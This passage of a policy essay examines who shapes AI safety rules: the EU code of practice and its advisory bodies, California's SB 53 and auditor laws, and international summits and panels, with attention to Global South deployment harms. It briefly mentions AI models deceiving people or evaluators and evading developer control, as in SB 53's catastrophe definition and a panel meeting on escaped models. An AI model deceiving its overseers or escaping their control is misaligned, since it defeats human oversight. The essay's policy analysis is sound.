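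### Influence over the list and over the limit

Participants had some influence over the list of risks. After the objections of spring 2025, risks to fundamental rights moved from a list that companies could ignore to one they had to consider. Nobody can tell how much of this change was due to the hundreds of written comments and how much to seven legislators with access to the Commission's vice-president. The legislators could object in time because the chairs had published the draft, and they sent their letter two weeks later. By contrast, outsiders usually see a company's framework only once it is in force.

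Participants had very little influence over how much risk was acceptable. Under the code's first commitment, each company writes a framework to ensure that the systemic risks from its models are "acceptable", and sets the criteria for what is acceptable (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu). A thousand participants could therefore argue about whether cyberattack or discrimination belonged on the list of risks, but not about how likely a serious cyberattack would have to be before a company held back a model. The third draft also dropped numerical performance indicators, which outsiders could have used to check whether a company was keeping its commitments, and the chairs told participants not to expect them in the final version.

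The thirteen experts in charge of the drafting did not set the limit either, but left that decision to the companies. This is a reason for caution in blaming technical specialists for excluding the public.

This is partly because the code is voluntary. Its value to the Commission depended on companies signing it, and in July 2025 it was still uncertain whether the largest would. A provider that refused to sign could damage the code far more than Reporters Without Borders could. A binding rule would have given companies less leverage, although they would still have lobbied.

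The Commission could answer that elected legislators made the main decision when they passed the Act, and that numerical limits would have been premature in a first code, given how little anyone could measure. It can also reject a framework it finds inadequate. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026, so a regulator may eventually decide whether a company's idea of "acceptable" is good enough.

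### The scientific panel and the advisory forum

Two permanent bodies now advise the Commission on enforcing the Act. The Commission appointed both on June 1, 2026, almost a year after the final code was published, so neither had any part in drawing up the list of risks.

| | Scientific panel | Advisory forum |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 60 independent experts | 174 appointed members and five permanent bodies |
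| Selection | Expertise, and independence from AI providers | Balance between industry, civil society and academia, plus recognised expertise in AI |
| Raising a concern | May send a formal alert on its own initiative | May write opinions when the Commission or the national governments' AI Board asks |
| Company information | May ask the Commission to demand it | No such power in the Act |

The panel's strongest power is to send a "qualified alert". Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, it can do so if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, and the Commission may then investigate. An alert needs a majority of the members, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. A request for company information needs a third, or 20 votes, but the AI Office can refuse it, for instance if the panel doesn't need the information. Panel members can also test models on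 the Commission's behalf and help to develop the benchmarks.

None of this gives the panel control over a threshold, but the panel can prompt the Commission to look into a risk by sending an alert. Its alerts aren't confined to the code's four risks, so it could in principle send one about discrimination. The European Commission's *Article 67* lets the advisory forum set up sub-groups and requires it to meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report, but gives it no way to make the Commission look into anything.

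The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) calls for expertise in fundamental rights and equality on the scientific panel "as appropriate". The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* gives a narrower summary of the members' expertise, covering subjects such as capability evaluation, misuse, cyberattack and the measurement of computing power. The membership is more varied than this summary and includes the philosopher Judith Simon and the legal scholar Michèle Finck.

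The safety community is well represented on the panel. Members include Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, Hjalmar Wijk, who has worked at METR, and Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. Members may not work for a provider during their term, but they may have done so before. Ten members belong to one European research network, according to ELLIS (2026), and five are current or former members of a single Cambridge centre, according to the University of Cambridge. One of the five, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, chairs the panel.

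Four of the thirteen people who drafted the code also sit on the panel: Bengio, Samwald, Markus Anderljung and Céline Castets-Renard. They know the text better than almost anyone, which is useful for enforcement. But if the panel has to advise that the required list is too short, one of its members will have chaired the group that wrote the list.

The forum is broader, but its members still need recognised expertise in AI, so experience-based knowledge alone would probably not qualify someone for membership. Three of its five permanent members are technical standards bodies, and the other two are the EU's agencies for cybersecurity and for fundamental rights.

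In *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) counted 36 people from registered non-profits among the 174, about a fifth. ECNL, which has a member on the forum, considers this too few for the balance that the Act requires. The count is rough, because trade associations can register as non-profits and some academics share the campaigners' aims.

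ECNL also objected that the forum was appointed nine months after applications closed, too late to comment on guidelines and amendments from the first half of 2026. Applications for the scientific panel closed in the same month, and the Commission appointed both bodies on the same day, so the delay does not show that the Commission put scientists first. Companies that signed the code did not have to wait for either body because they have their own taskforce. It held its fourth meeting, on the safety and copyright chapters, while the forum was still settling its rules of procedure, according to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*.

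On October 9, 2026, the scientific panel held a special meeting on models that had escaped human control and on AI that improves itself. The panel can also hold hearings to collect evidence from stakeholders, and the Commission must publish who took part and what they concluded. A hearing would let affected people give evidence to a body that can send an alert, an opportunity the consultation on the code did not offer. At least three panel members must request a hearing, and the chair may still refuse.

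## California's frontier AI law and whose warnings it protects

California, like the European Union, lets AI companies decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. Its main law on advanced AI, Senate Bill 53, also protects some employees who warn that their company's work has become dangerous. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026.

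### What SB 53 counts as a catastrophe

The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

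- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

This threshold is much lower than the one in OpenAI's framework. An earlier draft of the law set the number at 100 people, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. But the kinds of danger the law covers are close to those in the companies' own frameworks, and the words "single incident" exclude harm that accumulates. If a chatbot encouraged sixty people to injure themselves in sixty separate conversations, the harm would not legally be a catastrophe, even though the number of victims would exceed the law's threshold of fifty.

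SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the figure in the EU's Act. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, and most duties apply only to large developers. They must publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds, assess risks, use outside evaluators and respond to incidents. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results.

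Some information goes only to the state. Large developers regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models inside the company. All frontier developers must report within 15 days any "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control of a model that injures someone. If lives are in imminent danger, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours.

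The law sets no limit on risk. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only makes developers explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The law does make a company's promises enforceable, since a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A single penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any large developer, and far less for OpenAI or Anthropic. The penalty also gives companies a reason to promise little, and the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues found in many frameworks would be hard to enforce.

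### Which employees can raise an alarm

SB 53's new whistleblower rules protect only a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) supports this reading. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, still applies to other employees, and SB 53 confirms that they can use it to report violations of SB 53.

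| | Staff responsible for critical safety risks | Other employees |
|---|---|---|
| What they can safely report | A violation of SB 53, or a serious public danger from catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken a law | A suspected violation of a law, including SB 53 |
| Anonymous channel inside a large developer | Required | Not required |
| Lawsuit over retaliation | Yes | Yes |

The most important difference is in the top row. Because SB 53 sets no limit on risk, a company could follow its framework exactly and still release a dangerous model. A covered employee could report that danger to the state, but a colleague in another department would first have to find a violation.

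### Four people with a warning

A safety researcher who tests whether models can help with biological weapons is clearly a covered employee. If she thinks her managers have misread a result, she can tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, her manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate, provided she has reasonable cause to believe that the danger is "specific and substantial". At a large developer, she can also report anonymously, and the company must update her every month on what it has done. The company must also share the reports with its officers and directors each quarter, except for anyone she has accused.

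If the company punishes her, she can sue for damages, a court order and her lawyers' fees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Once she shows that her warning contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. This burden of proof favors the employee, but California already applied it to ordinary whistleblower claims.

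The law protects her only if she reports to people on its list, which excludes journalists, outside evaluators and the public on social media. The state keeps her report out of public records, and from 2027 the attorney general will publish only anonymised totals. The public therefore has to rely on officials to act on the warning.

A data labeller has a weaker position. Suppose a contractor employs him to grade a model's answers, and he notices that the developer's instructions reward answers that reveal too much about pathogens. Grading answers probably doesn't make him "responsible" for critical safety risks. The definition doesn't specify who the employer must be, so a contractor's specialist in weapons testing might argue that it covers her. But the rules on retaliation bind only the frontier developer, so they don't apply to the labeller's employer.

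The general whistleblower law does protect him from his own employer if he reports a suspected violation. It gives him little protection if the developer drops the contractor and the contractor then has no work for him. It does not cover most freelancers or labellers in other countries. He may know more than many office staff about how the developer shaped the model's behaviour, yet the developer does not have to give him a channel for reporting what he knows.

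The third person answers calls for a phone company that is replacing her department with a chatbot. SB 53 does almost nothing for her because her employer isn't a frontier developer and the law doesn't count losing a job as an injury or property damage. If the chatbot misleads customers illegally, the general law protects her when she reports it. If the company has at least 75 employees and lays off 50 or more within 30 days, California law entitles her to 60 days' notice. The notice gives her time to look for work, but it doesn't give her a say in whether the chatbot is ready to replace her.

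Another bill, AB 1018, would let people opt out, correct the information and appeal when an automated system helps make an important decision about them, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018*. The Service Employees International Union (SEIU) in California and the campaign group TechEquity Action sponsored the bill, which was still waiting for a Senate vote in July 2026. It would help a worker whom software had rejected for a job, but it would do less for the phone worker, because a human manager can decide to automate a whole department. A union contract is probably her best way to get a say, and SEIU and the California Nurses Association have pledged to raise AI in bargaining, LAist reported.

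Under SB 53, a user whom a companion chatbot encouraged to hurt himself can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. But he would have to show something like a loss of control, and most harmful conversations would not qualify. The office "shall" review reports from developers but "may" review reports from the public, so he has no right to have his report reviewed.

Another 2025 law, SB 243, is much more useful to him. It requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to a machine if they might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis line. A user injured by a violation can sue, as he can under ordinary negligence law. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm away from children.

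### Who may audit an AI company

A 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement. They also removed audit rules from several other California AI bills. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) suggests a reason. Business groups opposing one such bill argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, without agreed standards or rules of conduct.

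Two laws that Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 are meant to build that profession. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls that companies need to comply with state law. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher rank, the "independent verification organization", which companies, non-profits, universities and individuals can apply for. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise, can assess the risks of AI systems, and are independent of the companies they assess.

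The agency runs both schemes and can suspend or remove auditors. Nine days after signing, Newsom issued an executive order moving some of the deadlines up to 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). Neither law requires any developer to hire an auditor.

Companies do have a reason to volunteer for audits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An early version of SB 813 would have protected developers much more by presuming that they had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified their model, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). An injured chatbot user would then have had to overcome that presumption while knowing much less than the company about how it built the model.

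The committee's list of supporters and opponents from July 2026 shows who took part in the argument over SB 813:

| Position | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Sponsor | Fathom |
| Support | Children Now, Mothers Against Media Addiction, Oakland Privacy, Omidyar Network, the Alliance for Secure AI and others |
| Support if amended | Encode, Secure AI Project |
| Oppose unless amended | California Chamber of Commerce |
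| Oppose | TechNet, Valley Industry and Commerce Association |

Parents' and privacy groups took part, and trade associations represented business. No union registered a position, and no major AI developer registered one under its own name. The chamber and TechNet had also signed the letter against AB 1405.

An earlier version of the bill would have created a seven-member commission to write standards for auditors, with one seat for a workers' representative. The chamber objected that seven people could not have the expertise to judge audits in every field from healthcare to cybersecurity. The final law has no commission and no guaranteed seat for workers. Instead, the agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and must consult labour groups, among others, "as appropriate".

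The critics have a very clear example here of an argument about expertise ending with fewer places for the public. It is weaker evidence of deliberate exclusion. The committee's staff had suggested working groups as one answer to the chamber's point, and the agency can still invite unions. The July list also does not show any union fighting for the seat.

### The evaluators' own problem

CalMatters reported on the new profession in October 2026, in an article that Jefferson Public Radio republished as *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who wrote AB 1405, worried that evaluators depend on the companies they assess. Some had told her that "we have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

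The new laws deal with only part of this. An auditor with the higher rank can accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, but an auditor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Legislators also softened a rule on auditors taking jobs at the companies they audit. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred them from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it, while the final version only bars them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

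Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compared the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She proposed that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators, an idea Anthropic also supports. The fund would help with payment, but companies would still control access to their models.

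Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that mandatory audits have a drawback too, since organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess a system only to satisfy a law. He and his colleagues also recommend that audits draw on experts in privacy, mental health, bias and physical safety as well as cybersecurity, and examine incentives inside the company. Their list would include many people whom the frontier frameworks leave out, but only as experts. AB 1405 lets any member of the public report an auditor's misconduct, but this does not let them challenge the standard the auditor applies.

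### The case for a narrow law

Supporters of a narrow law can point out that officials can enforce it. SB 53 applies to a few companies, and its thresholds for deaths, damage and computing power are fairly easy to check. A company can tell in advance whether the law covers it. A law against every harm from AI would reach nearly every employer that uses software, and courts would spend years deciding which harms counted.

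AB 1018 shows how hard the wider approach is. Legislative staff estimated that the bill could cost local agencies, state agencies and the courts hundreds of millions of dollars, LAist reported. SB 53 passed within a year of its introduction, but it might well have failed if its sponsors had added hiring software and workplace surveillance.

The other argument for keeping SB 53 narrow is that each harm can have its own statute. California has laws on deepfakes, watermarks, children's online safety and automated decisions, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. This approach works well for the chatbot user, whom SB 243 helps more than a broader SB 53 would. It does little for the phone worker, since the existing laws give her notice but no part in the decision.

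The narrow definition of a protected employee is harder to defend. Supporters could argue that safety staff are best able to recognise a catastrophic danger, and that wider protection would invite confused reports and leaks of trade secrets. But SB 53 already addresses both risks by requiring reasonable cause to believe in a specific and substantial danger, and by protecting only reports made to officials or people inside the company. An engineer outside the safety team who meets that test has evidence as good as a safety colleague's. Collins and Evans would judge both employees by what they know, and the law could do the same by keeping the test and dropping the restriction on jobs.

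### Labour's answer

Unions and their allies reply that separate statutes don't give workers a voice while companies and officials are still deciding what the rules should be. The Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* warns that halting state laws on workplace technology would leave workers facing "default norms being shaped without their voice", and urges unions to negotiate limits on surveillance, data use, displacement and management by algorithm. The British union federation TUC (2026) also argues that employers can adopt AI effectively only if they draw on the practical experience of the people expected to use it.

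This argument is strong for workplaces. The phone worker knows which customers' problems the chatbot can't solve, and a test designed without her could easily miss them. The argument is much weaker for thresholds for weapons capabilities, where most workers have no more claim to a say than the rest of the public.

SB 53 does give unions a formal role in a separate matter, the planning of a public computing cluster called CalCompute. If the state funds it, three of the planning group's 14 members will represent workers' organisations. The officials who review the law's definitions each year must consider input from stakeholders "including academics, industry, the open-source community, and governmental entities", which leaves room for unions but doesn't name them. Their review covers only which models and developers fall under the law, so there is no regular opportunity to question the figure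 of 50 people or the list of dangers.

SB 53 also overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically concerns how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A single state rule is easier for companies to follow, and few city councils could judge a weapons evaluation. But residents who find the state law too weak can no longer press their own city to go further on this subject, a route that helped opponents of face recognition.

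Unions and AI safety groups can take common positions on AI. Encode, a co-sponsor of SB 53 (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025), signed a joint statement on AI published by the Economic Policy Institute. Other signatories included the AFL-CIO (the largest American union federation), the Communications Workers of America and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk.

A conference planned for November 20, 2026 at the Palace of Westminster in London aimed to bring some of these groups together. Baroness Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, was to host it, and institutes at Oxford and Harvard convened it. The programme in Democratic Intelligence's *AI* (2026) describes an invitation-only meeting of 100 policymakers, lab staff, trade unionists and scholars that would end with a public pledge. The speakers included John Chadfield of Britain's Communication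 Workers Union, Spain's labour minister Yolanda Díaz, and Markus Anderljung, who helped draft the European code.

Its subject was "worker voice inside frontier AI labs". Organising there could help people whom SB 53 leaves out, because a union can represent an engineer or an office assistant whether or not either is responsible for critical safety risks. Data labellers would benefit only if the labs' unions and managers agreed to include contractors' staff. The phone worker would need a union at her own company.

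## International AI safety meetings and scientific panels

Most people who will use AI systems live outside California and the European Union and have no say in the rules made there. Governments have tried to deal with AI risk across borders through meetings and scientific panels. In 2023 the British government held a small, invitation-only summit, and in 2026 the United Nations held a meeting open to every government. Wider participation brought new objections, but it has not yet changed much about what safety specialists test.

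### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 120 organisations besides the host: 27 governments, 40 companies and industry bodies, 46 universities and civil society groups, and seven international bodies. Half of the 40 companies and industry bodies were based in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

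The list includes some critics of the industry, including the AI Now Institute, where Khlaaf and Myers West work, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. It also includes members and funders of the AI safety community, such as the Alignment Research Center and Open Philanthropy, but no trade unions. Three African governments took part (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda).

More than 100 civil society groups, including the TUC, signed a letter calling the summit "a missed opportunity" that had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. Progress Online's *Sunak's AI Safety Summit*, which reports the letter, adds that five of the companies had a combined market value of $6.55 trillion, while the Alan Turing Institute, a leading British research charity, had an annual income of £51 million. Market value and annual income measure different things, but the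 gap in resources was enormous.

Matt Clifford, who led the planning, said the summit was limited to about 100 people because the venue was small and he wanted a tightly focused meeting, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). These reasons explain why the list was short, but not why it included Sony and Salesforce and no unions.

Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, defended the focus on frontier models rather than the list, arguing that international discussions had lacked in-depth work devoted solely to such models. Marsh, in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, replied for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch that many well-funded organisations already worked on frontier risks, often with links to technology companies. He thought governments should give their attention to people without such backing. He noted that technology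 companies had spent €113 million on lobbying the EU in a year, compared with roughly €2 million from a main philanthropic fund for European civil society groups working on AI.

Marsh was right about think tanks and donors, but Donelan had a point about governments, few of which could test an advanced model in 2023. AI companies agreed to let governments test models before release, which addressed this problem and was the summit's most practical result. The 28 governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration also agreed that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI, and singled out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

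The series of summits that began at Bletchley reached India in February 2026 as the AI Impact Summit. According to Digital Watch's *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact Rethinking AI Governanc* (2026), speakers at one session said that the subject had moved from existential risk towards everyday governance. Lourino Chemane, who leads work on Mozambique's AI strategy, described safety there as "the protection of people, not only systems". Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, complained that almost all the political leaders and chief executives who had spoken on the main stage the day before were men.

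### Geneva, July 2026

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. The General Assembly had mandated it, and every government had an equal seat, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. Technology companies, academics and civil society groups also attended, and organisations and individuals had made more than 1,500 written submissions over the previous six months.

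| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Geneva, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Convened by | British government | UN General Assembly |
| Governments | 27 guests and the host | Open to all |
| Approach to safety | Risks from the most advanced models | Making national rules compatible |
| Main objection | Workers and communities were left out | A few countries and companies write the standards |

In the submissions, only governments put capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, computing power and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that the meeting gave "every country a seat at the table", according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Those seats belonged to governments, though, and a government does not always speak for people harmed by an AI system, particularly one it bought.

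The best account of the safety session is Liz Orembo's *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026). Orembo works at Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation, and sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy. She reports that the session was about how to make national frameworks work together (interoperability), so speakers did not discuss what safety means. Scientists warned that frontier models can deceive people. Some governments argued for compatible systems built on common standards, while most Global South governments talked about power and capacity.

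Three delegates objected in ways that go beyond asking for money:

- A delegate from Pakistan observed that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards.
- A delegate from South Africa demanded frameworks that reflect the realities of developing countries.
- Costa Rica's science minister pointed out that when AI infrastructure is concentrated in a few places, so is the evidence about its risks.

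The Costa Rican objection is the most interesting because it does not depend on anyone acting in bad faith. Researchers study the systems they can access, in the languages they speak, so even a panel of scrupulous scientists summarising the published evidence would reproduce its gaps.

The organisers could defend their choice of subject, because in two days governments have a reasonable chance of agreeing to recognise one another's tests and very little chance of agreeing on a definition of safety. But a session on compatible frameworks is most useful to countries that already have a framework. According to UN trade and development figures published the year before, fewer than a third of developing countries had a national AI strategy, and 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

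### Who sits on the scientific panels

Two international bodies summarise the science for governments. One, the International AI Safety Report, grew out of the Bletchley summit and is chaired by Yoshua Bengio. More than 100 independent experts wrote the second edition, published on February 3, 2026. More than 30 countries, along with bodies such as the EU and the OECD, nominated members of an advisory panel, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) come from universities, policy institutes such as Demos and the Carnegie Endowment, and the evaluation group Apollo Research. Britain provides the secretariat.

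The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI for three years. They came from more than 2,600 candidates, through an open call and an independent review. The panel has to be balanced by gender and include all five of the UN's regional groups. Eight members come from African countries. Each member serves in a personal capacity and has promised not to take instructions from any government. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund paid for the work.

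The General Assembly still chose members for "outstanding expertise in AI and related fields". As with the Delphi panel and the EU's scientific panel, this requirement excludes people whose only qualification is having lived or worked with a faulty system. Members may also work outside their home countries, so the list of nationalities doesn't show how many know the hospitals or benefits offices there at first hand.

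The two bodies overlap in leadership. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, and he also chaired one of the groups that drafted the European code. He is an obvious choice for each role, but as a result several institutions looking for independent advice have relied on the same person. The UN panel also cites the International AI Safety Report on some central points, including the claim that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. Governments that read both documents should not count this as two separate findings.

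But the UN panel produced a wider list of risks. Its members include specialists in health, children's rights and African languages as well as machine learning, and the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers all of these subjects alongside cyberattack and loss of control. Some of the difference comes from the panel's mandate, which includes opportunities and impacts as well as risks, rather than from the mix of members.

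### What the UN panel found about poorer countries

The panel concluded that the Global South is disproportionately exposed to AI risks because it relies on foreign software, has limited local capacity to contain the damage, and has gaps in data that make systems perform worse. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers train and optimise models for only a small fraction of them.

Models also produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. This should worry even people who care only about catastrophic misuse, because a filter that blocks a dangerous request in English may let it through in another language. A developer that tests mostly in English could therefore overestimate its protections.

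The panel's most vivid examples concern Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into "You have been given intravenous insecticides". It also turned smallpox into syphilis and gonorrhoea into diabetes. The panel took these examples from a 2025 study and did not name the software, so although they are good evidence that such errors happen, they reveal little about how often the newest models make them.

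Other findings suggest that local work is worthwhile. In one national health service, an assistant built into the public health app was right in 93% of first-line assessments of patients, compared with 85% for a similar foreign product. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and the benefit depended on an existing network that gave patients follow-up treatment.

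Orembo says the panel warned that AI systems are "least predictable" in low-resource settings. That claim is stronger than the findings above that systems perform worse in many languages and that harm is harder to limit where institutions are weak.

### Passing every test and still doing harm

Orembo separates model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceiving its users, carrying out a cyberattack or helping someone build a weapon. Deployment risks arise once an organisation uses the system with particular people, and include discrimination, surveillance, failures in a local language, and decisions that nobody can challenge. She accepts that model risks deserve serious attention, but complains that international safety work measures them and largely neglects deployment risks.

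Suppose a developer tests a new model for deception and for its ability to help with weapons and cyberattacks, and the model stays below every threshold. A software firm builds a medical translation app on it, and a clinic treating Tigrinya-speaking refugees buys the app because none of its staff speak the language. A nurse types in a sentence about antibiotics, and the patient reads that she has been injected with insecticide. She pulls out the drip and leaves. The clinic records that she refused treatment, and nobody reports an error because no one on the staff can read the translation.

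The developer's test results are all still correct. The model can't help anyone make a weapon, and it did not deceive its evaluators. But the tests did not cover the language, and they could not account for the clinic having no one to check the translation.

Some invented numbers show how the causes combine. Suppose another clinic uses the same app for 1,000 instructions a month in a language the model handles well. The app gets ten dangerously wrong, and bilingual nurses catch nine, so one reaches a patient. In Tigrinya, the app gets 50 of 1,000 dangerously wrong, and all 50 reach patients because nobody catches them. The Tigrinya clinic's patients therefore receive 50 times as many dangerous instructions. The model's weakness in Tigrinya accounts for a factor of five, and the lack of bilingual nurses for a factor of ten.

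The factor of five complicates Orembo's distinction. Poor Tigrinya is a property of the model, and its developer could have found it in a laboratory with the help of a few fluent health workers. Mistranslation is therefore a good reason to add to the list of model tests. Her other examples, which include credit scores that shut informal workers out of borrowing and an automated welfare system that offers no appeal, fit the category of deployment risk better. A more accurate welfare system would make fewer mistakes, but the people it wrongly refused would still have no way to appeal.

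The UN panel similarly concluded, on technical grounds, that evaluators must assess the deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users, rather than the model alone. Kroll and colleagues made the same argument about healthcare software in the United States, so the problem also affects rich countries. It is worse in poor countries, which have fewer courts, regulators and journalists to notice a failure.

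Defenders of frontier testing can fairly reply that an AI-assisted pandemic or an attack on a power grid would also do the most damage where hospitals and repair crews are stretched. The panel itself found the Global South especially vulnerable to misuse. Neglecting model risks would therefore not help African countries, whose clinics need someone to test for both kinds of risk.

### How AI safety institutes get to test models

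AI safety institutes, government bodies that evaluate advanced models, do much of that testing. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the idea to a taskforce that Britain set up in 2023. Britain and the United States announced their institutes that November, and Japan followed in February 2024. All three are technical bodies with no regulatory powers.

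AI safety institutes rely on companies to voluntarily grant access to their models, often before release, and can't compel a company that refuses. The UN panel found that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, despite some legal disclosure rules. Araujo and colleagues report the criticism that the institutes' closeness to industry, though productive, could affect their impartiality. The European AI Office does some of the same work, but it is also a regulator.

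In October 2024 seven jurisdictions had an AI safety institute or a similar body: Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. The following month those seven, plus Australia, South Korea and Kenya, launched an international network. Its members have since replaced "safety" with "measurement" in its name, a change Hall attributed to political preferences.

Kenya was the only African member when the network launched, and Orembo writes that very few countries from the Global South take part. Membership lets a country help shape the network's methods but doesn't oblige any company to open a model to that country's testers. A government outside the network has neither a say in the methods nor guaranteed access to models, and must rely on results from elsewhere, usually without knowing which languages or uses the testers covered.

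### Shared standards

Guterres argued in Geneva that when countries agree on how to test AI, measure risk and assign responsibility, safety "travels with the technology". The case for this is strong because testing is expensive. Britain committed about £100 million to its institute up to 2030, and most governments could not afford to do the same. If they can trust shared results, they get protection almost free. The UN panel's experts warned that countries without scientific evidence would be at a greater disadvantage, according to IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026).

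Some safety test results apply across countries. A model that can break into a bank's network in London can probably do it in Nairobi, so Kenya gains nothing by paying to repeat the test. But a result about medical advice in English may be worthless in Tigrinya, and could even do harm if a health ministry reads "tested for safety" and stops asking questions. At the summit in India, Sara Hooker, co-founder of the company Adaption Labs, suggested that developers report which languages they cover and what they have not tested. Buyers could then spot gaps before patients encountered them.

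Orembo's second objection, which better labels would do less to answer, is that common instruments such as transparency reports and voluntary commitments assume working courts, data protection authorities, reliable electricity, and a press able to expose failures. Where these are missing, a published report that might otherwise lead to a lawsuit or a scandal may change nothing. The Indian eye-screening programme supports her argument, as its software helped patients only because there were already clinics to treat them.

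Orembo wants international safety benchmarks to include African languages and conditions, so she is not arguing against shared standards as such. She objects to their content and to who supplies the evidence for it.

### A regional institute for Africa

Orembo proposes a safety institute run through the African Union, which would pool scarce specialists instead of having 54 countries each build their own. It could build on the Union's existing data policy and AI strategy. Kenya has started at the national level with a "sandbox" in which its communications regulator supervises new AI applications. The UN panel also names regional institutes as a way to build capacity.

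Orembo wants evaluators who can tell when a Tigrinya sentence is wrong and who know how an East African mobile-money scam works. In Collins and Evans's terms, these people have contributory expertise that the existing institutes mostly lack. She is asking for more expertise, located elsewhere, rather than for a public vote to replace evaluators. She would also give a central place to civil society groups, which often encounter harm long before it appears in official reports, though she does not specify what rights they would have.

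Pooling makes particular sense for languages whose speakers live in different countries. Without it, Eritrea and Ethiopia would each need their own Tigrinya test. Access may also be less of an obstacle than it seems. Evaluators testing a model's help with weapons want a version with its safeguards off, which only the developer can supply, but they can test a translation app with the ordinary product and some fluent nurses. The institute could therefore start on the harms Orembo cares about most without any company's permission.

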